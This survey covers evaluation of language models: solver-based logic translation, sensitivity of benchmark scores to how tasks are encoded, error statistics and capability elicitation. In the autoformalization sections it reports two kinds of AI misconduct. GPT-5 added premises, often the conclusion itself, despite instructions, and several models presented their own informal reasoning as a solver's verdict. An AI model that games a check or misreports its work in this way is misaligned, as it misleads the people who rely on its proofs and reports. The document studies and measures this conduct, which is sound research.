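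Two early systems of this kind, Logic-LM and LINC, appeared in 2023. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model so it can revise its translation, as Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) note in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. In LINC, the model translates each problem ten times, the solver Prover9 labels the conclusion true, false or uncertain for each version, and LINC uses the most common label as its answer.

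In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) found syntax errors in 13% of GPT-4's translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 38% of those by StarCoder+, a smaller model. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible ways, for example as a property in Summer(July4) and as a thing in Loves(Alex, Summer). Prover9 rejects such formulas, so these errors don't cause unnoticed wrong answers. Newer methods can prevent many syntax errors. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) has the model build a tree of logical parts instead of writing the formula directly, which guarantees correct syntax.

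The table compares LINC with GPT-4's own step-by-step reasoning in prose on 182 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts.

| GPT-4 on FOLIO | Reasoning in prose | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| Problems it labelled "uncertain" | 41% | 57% |
| Accuracy when it answered "true" or "false" | 81% | 93% |
| Share of true and false conclusions it found | 75% | 60% |

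The overall scores are too close to separate, but LINC returned "uncertain" more often, and its "true" and "false" answers were more often correct. Lost information explains both differences. In first-order logic, removing a premise can make a proof impossible but can never create one. So a translation that leaves out a fact may change "true" or "false" to "uncertain", but it can't change "true" to "false".

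Leaving out a condition is more dangerous. If the translation of the sentence about Tom loses the word "red", the formula means that he likes every cat. This is a stronger claim than the original, and the solver can use it to prove things that the original doesn't imply.

LINC did much better on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems with short, regular sentences. GPT-4 scored 98.3% with LINC, 26 points more than with step-by-step reasoning, even though the problems averaged 18.8 premises. A solver can handle long chains of deduction if the sentences are easy to translate.

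### Meaning errors

A solver can't detect when a grammatical formula has the wrong meaning. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge such errors indirectly, by whether the final answer is right. This test is weak because the correct answer for about a third of FOLIO conclusions is "uncertain". A translation that has lost most of the premises will often lead to that answer, because the solver can't prove the conclusion true or false from what remains.

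Brunello and colleagues tested translation directly by giving each model a sentence and a list of symbols with their meanings, then using a solver to check whether the model's formula was equivalent to a reference. OpenAI's o3-mini got 94% right on 159 sentences from a logic course and 80% on 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. The FOLIO figure probably understates its ability, because some of the reference formulas are wrong. But supplying the symbols spared the models the difficult step of deciding which properties and relations the formulas should use.

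Even at these rates, errors are frequent over a whole problem. A FOLIO problem has about five premises and a conclusion. At 80% per sentence, the chance of translating all six correctly is 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%, and at 94% it is 69%. Systems can score higher because some premises don't matter, some errors are harmless, and some broken translations give "uncertain" when that is the right answer.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, which the models had to translate and prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When the models did both jobs together, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of their files. The researchers found no systematic pattern of models changing the premises to make a proof succeed, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Instead, the models usually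 reported that they couldn't prove the conclusion.

Some errors went unnoticed, however. One conclusion referred to "a design by Max", meaning one he created, but DeepSeek-R1 translated it as one he adores. Lean accepted the proof even though the answer was wrong, and another model checking the translations missed the mistake.

That checker also judged the translation faithful in 95 of 124 cases where a valid proof led to a wrong answer. A valid proof from correctly translated premises should give the right answer, so in those 95 cases the benchmark's answer may have been wrong, the problem may have had two reasonable readings, or the checker may have missed a translation error.

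When the researchers split the task into translation and then proof, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, despite instructions to keep the translation fixed. In 59 of the 105 cases they examined, the new premise was the conclusion itself. A program can detect such additions by comparing the files from the two steps, but this doesn't catch mistakes already in the first translation, where DeepSeek-R1's errors tended to be.

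### Unstated premises

People leave out facts their readers already know, but a solver needs them spelled out. In one of LINC's failures, one premise was that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the next was that Harry read the book "Walden". GPT-4 translated the second as Reads(Harry, Walden). Prover9 couldn't derive that Harry gained knowledge, because the translation didn't include the implicit fact that Harry is a person. It also left out that Walden is a book, even though the original premise included this.

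A faithful translation can even lower a model's score, as happened with a FOLIO problem about the Olympics. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Games. Proving the conclusion requires a rule that medals won in the host city count as medals won at the Games. GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about Tokyo, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as a premise. It then answered "uncertain", apparently treating the added premise as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Games, which made it identical to the conclusion. It answered "true", the expected answer, and the checker didn't detect the mistranslation.

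In legal text, it can be unclear which unstated premises a reader may assume. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled several hundred examples from real confidentiality agreements. They counted a statement as *entailed* only if the contract's text and the statement's negation could not both be true. Under this rule, 71 examples changed from "entailed" to "neutral", meaning that the text neither entails nor contradicts the statement, and 18 changed from "contradicted" to "neutral".

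One clause lets a company use information only for the purpose it was disclosed for. A lawyer might conclude that the company may not use it for purposes outside the agreement, though strictly this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The two annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples, mostly about whether a statement was entailed or neutral.

Using a solver reduced one kind of error by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and increased another. When the model judged the prose directly, it labeled neutral statements as entailed in 20.3% of all examples and entailed statements as neutral in 2.5%. When it translated the text into formulas and the Z3 solver gave the verdict, these figures were 3.9% and 5.4%. The model had been filling gaps in the text with assumptions, whereas Z3 uses only the assumptions in the formulas. But a model can also write false assumptions into the formulas.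 One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause doesn't mention.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues also asked five models what verdict Z3 would reach on the formulas each had written. All five scored 5 to 21 points higher than Z3. Part of this gap arose because code that wouldn't run counted as wrong for Z3. All of Claude's code ran, but 29% of Llama 3.1 8B's didn't. The models also often gave a definite verdict where Z3's was neutral, in 15% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for Qwen2.5-72B (29% if invalid code is excluded). They were evidently reasoning informally and presenting the result as Z3's, so their higher scores don't show that the formulas were good.

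### Translating back

Amrollahi and colleagues looked for translation errors without using reference formulas. A model translated a rule into logic, the formula back into prose, and that prose into logic again. The solver Z3 then checked whether the first and last formulas were equivalent. The test rules came from Texas traffic and wildlife law, and the models shared a fixed list of symbols.

The two formulas matched for 45% to 67% of rules, depending on the model (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2) and the area of law. A mismatch doesn't mean that the first translation was wrong, because the error may have occurred in a later step. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's first translations with the original rules, without knowing which had passed the check. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful, as were 13 of the 14 that had passed. The other four each had a minor fault. The check therefore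 raises many false alarms, and the sample is too small to show how well it separates faithful translations from faulty ones.

The system can also repair a failed rule by having a model identify the step that went wrong, redo it and repeat the later steps. With up to three attempts, this raised the share of matching rules to between 79% and 86% when one model did all the work. When Claude identified the faulty step for GPT-5.2, the share reached 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules. Rules with exceptions, or with limits that depend on another quantity, remained difficult. Sometimes the translation back into prose turned an exception into a positive requirement, which gave the final formula the opposite meaning.

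The check can also pass when a condition has been lost. If the first translation drops a condition, the prose made from it will probably lack that condition too, and so will the second formula, so the two formulas match. Catching this kind of error requires comparing the new prose with the original rule. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model for this comparison and found that about 16% of the rules that had passed the check had still changed in meaning. That figure is approximate because the small model isn't reliable on legal text.

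## What encoding sensitivity does to a benchmark score

A leaderboard usually gives each model one score, from one encoding. The benchmark's designer chose that encoding, for example by printing grids as comma-separated rows or tables in Markdown, and another careful designer could have chosen differently. The usual error bars are calculated as if the questions were a sample from all those the benchmark could have contained, but the encoding were the only one possible. It makes more sense to treat the encoding as a sample too, drawn from the many an evaluator could have used.

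### Mean, spread and consistency

Suppose a model attempts the same N items in K encodings, and let pⱼ be the share it solves in encoding j. Three numbers summarise the results:

- the *mean* is the average of the K scores;
- the *spread* is the best pⱼ minus the worst;
- the *consistency* is the share of items that the model solves in every encoding.

The table gives invented results for three models on ten row puzzles, numbered 1 to 10.

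| Model | Solved as digits | Solved as counts | Solved as sentences | Mean | Spread | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–7 | 1–7 | 1–7 | 70% | 0 points | 70% |
| B | 4–10 | 1–3, 7–10 | 1–6, 10 | 70% | 0 points | 10% |
| C | 1–4 | 1–8 | 1–9 | 70% | 50 points | 40% |

A and B would tie on a leaderboard that used any one of the three encodings. But A solves the same seven puzzles under every encoding, while B's success on nine of the ten depends on the encoding. The spread in scores across encodings shows C's sensitivity but not B's.

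Spread tends to grow as an evaluator adds encodings, while consistency falls or stays the same. If scores across encodings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected spread is about 12 points with five encodings and 19 with twenty. Spreads from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of encodings.

Chance also lowers consistency. Many models pick their words partly at random, so they may solve a puzzle in one run and fail it in the next. A model with a 70% chance of solving each puzzle in each run would solve only about 34% of them in all three runs, even if the encoding had no effect. Running one encoding three times would show how much of the inconsistency comes from chance.

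### Error from items and error from encodings

If the items and the encoding are both samples, the error in a mean score has two parts:

(standard error)² = σ²_item ÷ N + σ²_enc ÷ K

Here σ²_item is the variance across items, which is p(1 − p) for a model that solves a fraction p of the items, and σ²_enc is the variance of the model's score across encodings.

If a model solves 70% of a 500-item test and the encoding standard deviation is 5 points, the item term is 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500 = 0.00042. The encoding term is 0.05² = 0.0025 with one encoding and 0.0025 ÷ 5 = 0.0005 with five. The standard error is √0.00292, or 5.4 points, with one encoding and √0.00092, or 3.0 points, with five.

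| Items | Encodings | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 5.4 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 3.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5.0 points |

With only one encoding, adding items cannot bring the error below 5 points. It also makes the usual error bars more misleading, because they shrink around a score that may be off by several points. In this example, a 95% interval that accounts only for the choice of items would include the true average 54% of the time with 500 items and 20% of the time with 5,000.

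*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing used other models as judges. Intervals from a single judge and prompt worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they included the target only 78% of the time.

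Messing's own formula has more terms. The most relevant here is the *interaction* between items and prompts, which reflects that some items are easier in one version and others in another. Its variance is divided by N × K, so it shrinks as the total number of answers grows. The two-term formula includes this variance in the item term, so it slightly overstates the error when there are several encodings.

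When two models take a test in the same encoding, any effect that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the extent to which the encoding suits one model better than the other. Messing estimated something similar for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, using results for 17 models in six harnesses. The harness shifted models relative to one another with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which adds about 5 points (√2 × 3.5) to the standard error of a difference between two models. The leaderboard's intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, and Messing's separated none. (The leaderboard's intervals also ignored the choice of tasks, so the harness doesn't account for all of the change.)

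This assumes that the evaluator knows which encodings belong in the pool. *Generalizability theory*, the branch of statistics behind Messing's method, estimates how well a score predicts the scores that other equally acceptable conditions would have given. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that deciding which prompts are acceptable is a substantive question, not a technical one. Messing's strict rules require the benchmark content and answer format to stay the same. Presenting a row puzzle as digits in one prompt and as counts in another would break those rules, because the program that produces the counts does part of the model's work. An evaluator who pools both encodings will find a large σ_enc, but part of it will come from the difference between two tasks.

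The estimate of σ_enc is also rough if it comes from only a few encodings. With five encodings, a measured standard deviation of 5 points is compatible with a true value from 3 to 14 points.

### Early studies of formats and instructions

Two early studies made this problem widely known, though neither converted a task's content. In the first, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering around the text of a question. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Across several versions of LLaMA-2 and Falcon, the median spread was 7.5 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and the largest spread was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points, but this was measured across 320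 formats.

The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in about three-quarters of these reversals. There was also no generally good format to standardise on. A format that beat another for LLaMA-2-7B also beat it for LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

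The second study, *State of What Art?* by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), varied the wording of instructions across 20 models and 39 tasks, with about 175 to 240 checked paraphrases per task in its two main sets. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

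Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. In 15 of these 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is less surprising given that they could search hundreds of paraphrases for the worst pair and that each score came from only 100 samples.

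### ToRR: 35 versions of every table

ToRR, a benchmark for reasoning about tables, varied the encoding of the content itself. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) took about 100 examples from each of ten datasets and wrote every table in seven serializations, including HTML, JSON and Markdown. They combined each serialization with four perturbations: reordering the rows, reordering the columns, swapping rows with columns, and adding empty rows. Including the unperturbed tables, this gave 35 versions (7 × 5), and they tested 14 models on all of them.

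For each example, they took the best score in any version minus the worst, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap was 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, and 0.51 for Mixtral 8x7B. Yet no serialization was best overall, and a model's average score on a dataset typically differed by only about 0.05 between its best and worst serializations. Both results can be true because the models behaved like model B in the invented table. A change of format made them fail some examples and solve others, and most of the changes cancelled out. (The first gap is also larger because it compares 35 versions instead of seven.)

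A typical spread of 5 points across seven formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points, well below the standard deviation of 5 points in the worked example. With 500 items and 70% accuracy, the standard error would be 2.9 points using one encoding and 2.2 using five. Some spreads are much larger, such as 23 points for Llama 3.1 405B on one dataset.

Even so, the models' ranking depended heavily on the version. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues averaged over ten versions instead of using one, Kendall's W rose by more than 0.35, with the largest gain between about two and eight versions. On FinQA, a financial question set, W rose from 0.35 to 0.93 with 11 versions. On NumericNLG, where models describe scientific tables, it reached only 0.54.

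Small changes in score could reorder the models because ten of the 14 had overall scores between 0.43 and 0.50. Part of the improvement comes from overlap between the sets of versions. Two random sets of 11 versions out of 35 share three or four on average, so their rankings would agree better than those from single versions even if averaging had no other effect.

Rankings based on 50 examples, with each table shown in two formats, were about as stable as rankings based on 100 examples in one format. The interaction term predicts this, because if models fail different examples in different formats, a second format provides nearly as much new information as a second set of examples. Evaluators who can't easily write more questions can therefore improve a ranking with little extra work by adding a second format.

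### Variants of school maths problems

Another line of research changes a problem's details but keeps its structure. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark, contains 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the names and numbers changed. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

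Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the models. The 5,000 variants aren't 5,000 independent items, because all 50 variants of a hard question tend to be hard. They therefore used a *mixed model*, a statistical model that gives every original question its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of being a variant + difficulty of the question

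Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is probably real for some models, but it is less general than the original claim. Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. When they added a term for number size, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight. Those four may have been worse at arithmetic with large numbers, and no more dependent on familiar wording than the others.

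A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, especially with only 100 original questions. All the models were small and fairly old, but the method applies directly to encodings. Five encodings of 500 items give 2,500 answers, and an analysis that treats these as independent will understate the error.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scorer

Strict scoring can reject a correct answer because of its form, as with "Sweden" and "SWE" in the medal table. If one prompt leads to replies in the expected form and another doesn't, the model looks sensitive to encoding even though only the form of its answers has changed.

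Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the usual automatic scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts on six benchmarks, and compared the usual scoring with marking by another language model. On a multiple-choice science quiz, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under the usual scoring, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5 when a language model marked the written answers instead. The average correlation between different prompts' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

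On MATH, a set of competition problems, scoring with a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as scoring with a language model.

Results in the earlier study by Sclar and colleagues support the objection. In one of their tasks, the model sorts stereotypes into four types. When they scored the model by which valid answer it gave the highest probability, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. When they instead required its reply to begin with the right answer, removing the same colons lowered accuracy from 61% to 33%. Their median spreads were also larger when they scored the replies, at 12 to 28 points depending on the model, partly because some formats often led to replies that weren't valid answers.

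Messing measured how prompt wording affected scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Across four prompts, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompt wording to 70%.

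The objection is stronger for average scores than for individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of answers, and all 12 prompts led to the same mark, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions. They present this as evidence of stability, but rewording the prompt changed whether the model was right on the other 27%, and on 48% of the questions in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A good scorer can remove most of the spread in average scores and still leave a model that resembles B.

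Strict matching also cannot easily explain the larger effects in planning. The checker there accepted any valid plan, and DeepSeek-R1 still lost 41% of its solved tasks when the names became meaningless. Strict matching might explain a little of GPT-5.2's drop on ARC grids when punctuation marks replaced the digits, since unfamiliar marks give a model more chances to format a grid wrongly.

### Whether newer models vary less

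In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that newer models are still sensitive to how a question is written, although Messing's narrow range on MMLU and the small differences between table formats in recent studies suggest that these models are steadier. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, irrelevant remarks and paraphrases to eight benchmarks. For each model, they split the variance in correctness into variance between questions and variance within questions, which arises when a model answers the same question sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Variance within questions was roughly half of the total for most open-weight models, and over a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

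These shares don't contradict Messing's 2.7%, because they measure something else. Model B scores 70% in every encoding, but its total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and 0.20 of that, or 95%, is within items. A large within-item share is therefore a poor predictor of how far a benchmark score will move between encodings.

The actual drops were moderate for the strongest models. Averaged over the four kinds of change, the worst version of each kind lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2.6 points, GPT-5's by 5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 11.5. Typos and other changes to words caused most of Claude's drop, while paraphrases lowered its score by only 0.4 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the variation within items may be chance. They also used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude's average drop on the most harmful changes,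 from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

A high score also limits how much a model's results can vary between encodings. A model that solves 98% of a test in its worst encoding has a spread of at most two points, but it might still be sensitive to encoding on harder questions. GPT-5.4's 18-point gap between Markdown and other formats appeared on difficult professional tables.

### Which studies changed only the encoding

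Most of these studies changed something other than the encoding of the content, or left room for another explanation.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What else could have affected the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering | Replies that weren't valid answers |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | Wording of the instructions | Slight changes of meaning; exact matching of answers |
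| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Format and layout of tables | Answers that depend on row order; scoring by shared words |
| Długosz and colleagues | Names and numbers in maths problems | Larger numbers; a new answer for each variant |
| Hua and colleagues | Wording of the prompt and labels of the options | Mistakes by the model that marked the answers |
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, padding, added remarks and paraphrases | Damaged words; chance variation between runs |

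ToRR comes closest to changing only the encoding, but it has three flaws. Reordering the rows changes the right answer to questions such as "Which ferry is listed first?", although ToRR reports that such cases are rare. One of the seven serializations runs all the cells together without marking where each row ends. For seven of the ten datasets, the score depends on how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, so a model can lose marks for phrasing the same answer differently.

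ToRR's typical standard deviation of about 2 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much a score varies with table format, though probably slightly high. It would be a poor estimate for grids or planning problems, where changing the encoding can change how much work the model has to do.

### When a system will use only one encoding

Averaging over encodings isn't always right. A company whose software sends every table to the model as HTML has no use for the other formats' scores. Its encoding is fixed, so σ²_enc isn't a source of error, and the ordinary error bars are correct. Sclar and colleagues accept testing a single format when building one system, but recommend reporting a range when comparing models in general.

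Mizrahi and colleagues suggest using the maximum score over prompts for someone building a particular application, and the average for a developer describing a new model. For platforms that serve many purposes, they multiply the maximum by 1 − (maximum − average). This last measure can favour an erratic model. Model C solves only 40% of the puzzles written as digits, but with a maximum of 90% and an average of 70% it gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, ahead of model A's 0.70.

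Taking the maximum also overstates performance, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If five encodings are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise testing the chosen prompt again on new items.

Other systems have to accept whatever their users paste in. The relevant score is then an average weighted by how often users choose each encoding. If 80% of users gave model C digits and 20% gave it sentences, it would solve 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% of their puzzles, compared with its unweighted mean of 70%. Consistency also matters, because a model like B may give two users different answers to the same problem.

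A benchmark's creators can't know which of these cases a reader has in mind. If they publish the score in each encoding and the results for each item, readers can calculate the figure they need.

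## Choosing an encoding to find out what a model can do

An average over encodings describes how well a model usually does, but reliable success in one encoding is enough to show that it can do a task at all. A model that reliably solves row puzzles written as counts can solve them in that form, however badly it does on digits. Failure on digits doesn't show that the model can't solve the puzzles, because it may still be able to solve them as counts, as sentences or in some form that nobody has tried.

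A small calculation shows how unequal the two results are as evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. A model with the ability shows it in 70% of encodings, and a model without it passes by luck 2% of the time. After a success, the chance that the model has the ability is 97%. After a failure, it is

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 23%

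If failures in different encodings were independent, three of them would lower the chance that the model can do the task to 3%, but they often aren't independent. Comma-separated rows, spaced digits and JSON all put a grid's vertical neighbours far apart, so a model that loses track of columns in one of them will probably do so in the others. If the three always fail together, the second and third tests add no information, and the chance stays at the 23% left by the first failure. An evaluator therefore learns more from a few encodings of different kinds than from many similar ones.

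The choice of encoding matters most when a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In Saadi and Wang's drug study, Qwen2.5-14B identified the uses of over a third of the drugs from their names but almost none from their SMILES strings. Those facts are harmless, but a test of knowledge about poisons that used only SMILES strings could miss what a model can recall from names, and developers could mistake the low score for evidence of safety.

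Which conversions count also depends on who would do them. If the concern is misuse, any conversion a person could run counts. If the concern is what a model might do on its own, a conversion counts only if the model can do it itself or has a tool that can.

### What elicitation guidance covers

Explicit advice on input format is hard to find. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, recommends giving a model suitable tools and at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. METR describes these recommendations as reasoned guesses from experience that it had not yet confirmed by experiment. An example protocol from METR (2024) gives guidance on allowing for elicitation gaps, which are abilities that a test failed to bring out. The misuse standard from the opening section adds better prompts and more computation per answer.

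These measures do not include changing how the task's content is written. Rewriting a table or grid could count as a "better prompt", but an evaluator working through the list could easily improve the instructions and leave the grid unchanged.

METR separates failures that more elicitation would probably remove from those it probably wouldn't, which helps evaluators decide what to fix. Misreading a grid looks like the first kind. But METR warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss its failures as spurious. An evaluator who suspects a reading problem should therefore re-encode the failed items and run them again, rather than assume that the model would have solved them.

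### Geometry in three notations

In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested three encodings and a prompt for converting between them. They took 158 problems about lengths, areas, ratios and angles from Indian school textbooks and wrote each in Euclidean, coordinate and vector notation. For example, a Euclidean version might give a right triangle's two shorter sides as 5 and 12 and ask for its area. The coordinate version would give the corners as points, and the vector version would give two sides as vectors. Gemini Pro drafted the versions and mathematicians checked them.

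Eleven models answered every version once, without worked examples. All eleven did worse on the vector versions than on the Euclidean ones, by up to 14 points. The difference was significant for six models in a test that compared the two versions problem by problem. Notation still affected the results for eight models after the researchers controlled for prompt length and symbol density.

Six of the models also took a second test, called *convert-then-solve*, in which they rewrote coordinate and vector problems in Euclidean form before solving them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with this conversion. The last column gives the consistency across the three notations, which Jawandhia and colleagues call Invariance@3.

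| Model | Euclidean | Coordinates | Vectors | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 → 94 | 53 → 96 | 46 → 96 | 40 → 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 → 95 | 56 → 96 | 45 → 97 | 39 → 95 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 45 → 91 | 44 → 90 | 35 → 88 | 27 → 79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77 → 87 | 78 → 89 | 72 → 86 | 66 → 77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 → 77 | 21 → 83 | 23 → 78 | 12 → 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 → 23 | 14 → 13 | 13 → 16 | 4 → 3 |

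Llama had the lowest consistency in the direct test, at 0.044, or 7 of 158 problems. Most of this shortfall comes from low ability rather than sensitivity to notation. Llama failed 111 of the problems in all three versions, and its consistency couldn't have been higher than its 13% accuracy on vectors.

Jawandhia and colleagues emphasise Gemini's 52-point gain on vectors. They conclude that strong models could already solve the problems but that the notation hindered them. They infer from Llama's near-zero gain that weak models have deeper limits.

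The Euclidean results make the first conclusion doubtful. Those problems were already in the target notation and needed no conversion, yet Gemini's score on them rose by 37 points. Its score on vector problems rose by 52 points, so conversion can account for only about 15 points of that gain. The same subtraction gives 16 points for Claude, 10 for Qwen, 7 for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-OSS. Most of the improvement must have another source, such as the extra working in a second pass, a different prompt or different marking.

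The answers may have been marked inconsistently. Jawandhia and colleagues prove that a model that is right in all three notations must have given the same answer in all three. Yet in the convert-then-solve test, Claude was scored as right in all three notations on 92% of problems but as giving the same answer on only 74%. One measure probably treated 1/2 and 0.5 as equal and the other didn't. In the direct test, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer in all three notations on 82% of problems but was marked right in all three on only 46%. So on about a third of these school problems, it gave the same answer each time and was marked wrong. Some of these may be real mistakes that don't depend on notation, but others may be faults in the answer key or the marking. If the direct test was marked more strictly than the convert-then-solve test, that difference would have raised scores in the second test for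 every notation, including the Euclidean one.

Only Llama's result supports the contrast between strong and weak models. The researchers included the slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as a second weak model, but it gained 55 points on vectors, more than Gemini did. Llama's result doesn't show that it lacks the geometry, because it may have made mistakes in the conversion or need a different kind of help.

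The vector problems may also take more work. To find the area of a right triangle from its two shorter sides, a model multiplies once and halves the result. With vectors in three dimensions, it may have to subtract coordinates, compute a cross product and find its length. A Euclidean version that states the side lengths removes some of these steps, much as the counting program did for the row puzzles.

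Whatever raised the scores, the direct test underestimated what these models could do. Claude scored between 46% and 60% in three different notations, then reached 96% with a different procedure. Similar scores across encodings don't show that an evaluator has found a model's limit, because a shared prompt, lack of working or marking error can lower them all.

### Six days of work on GPT-4o

An older result shows how much effort can go into a representation. In June 2024, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* described how Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, achieved a then-record score with GPT-4o. Today's models do far better on ARC, so the score is only of historical interest.

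Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each task, each an attempt to state the rule as code. He ran the programs on the demonstration pairs and chose among them by how well they reproduced the known outputs. This brought GPT-4o to 50% on the public test set. ARC Prize later reported 43% for a run of his method with 2,048 programs per task.

He took about six days to get from the main idea to 50%. In that time he wrote worked examples for the prompts, built better text representations of the grids, and adjusted the method by checking it against the training tasks. The result combines the encoding with a huge search and a change in the form of the answer, from a grid to a program, so we can't tell from it how many points the encoding contributed.

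In the comments on Redwood Research's blog, one reader found it odd to credit GPT-4o's intelligence rather than Greenblatt's cleverness in making the problem easier. Greenblatt replied that both deserved some credit. He agreed that much of his time had gone into the prompts and the representation, and that the result would have been much worse without them, but he said the method wouldn't have worked at all without GPT-4o or a similar model. He compared the representation to eyesight, since he would also do much worse at ARC if he couldn't see the puzzles.

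Other readers thought 8,000 attempts looked more like luck than reasoning. He answered that programs drawn at random from all possible programs would have done far worse, which seems right. Selecting among the attempts was also fair, because every task includes the demonstration outputs and any solver may check a rule against them.

The objection about credit is stronger if the score is meant to measure GPT-4o's own ability to cope with something new, because a person spent days working out how to show it the grids, with ARC in mind. It is much weaker if the question is what someone could achieve with GPT-4o. Six days of work by one skilled person is a modest effort, and an evaluator who had tried only the standard prompt would have badly underestimated what was possible.

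### Two memory settings on ARC-AGI-3

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, in ARC Prize's official test. The low score was surprising because the model had recently solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI traced much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

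OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings changed. The model kept its reasoning from one action to the next, and when the history grew too long, a summary replaced the older part. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. (The official 7.8% comes from a different set of games, so it isn't the right starting point for this comparison.)

These settings change the model's memory but not the encoding, since the model received each frame as text in both runs. The result is still relevant because it shows another way a test's setup can produce a low score that looks like a lack of ability.

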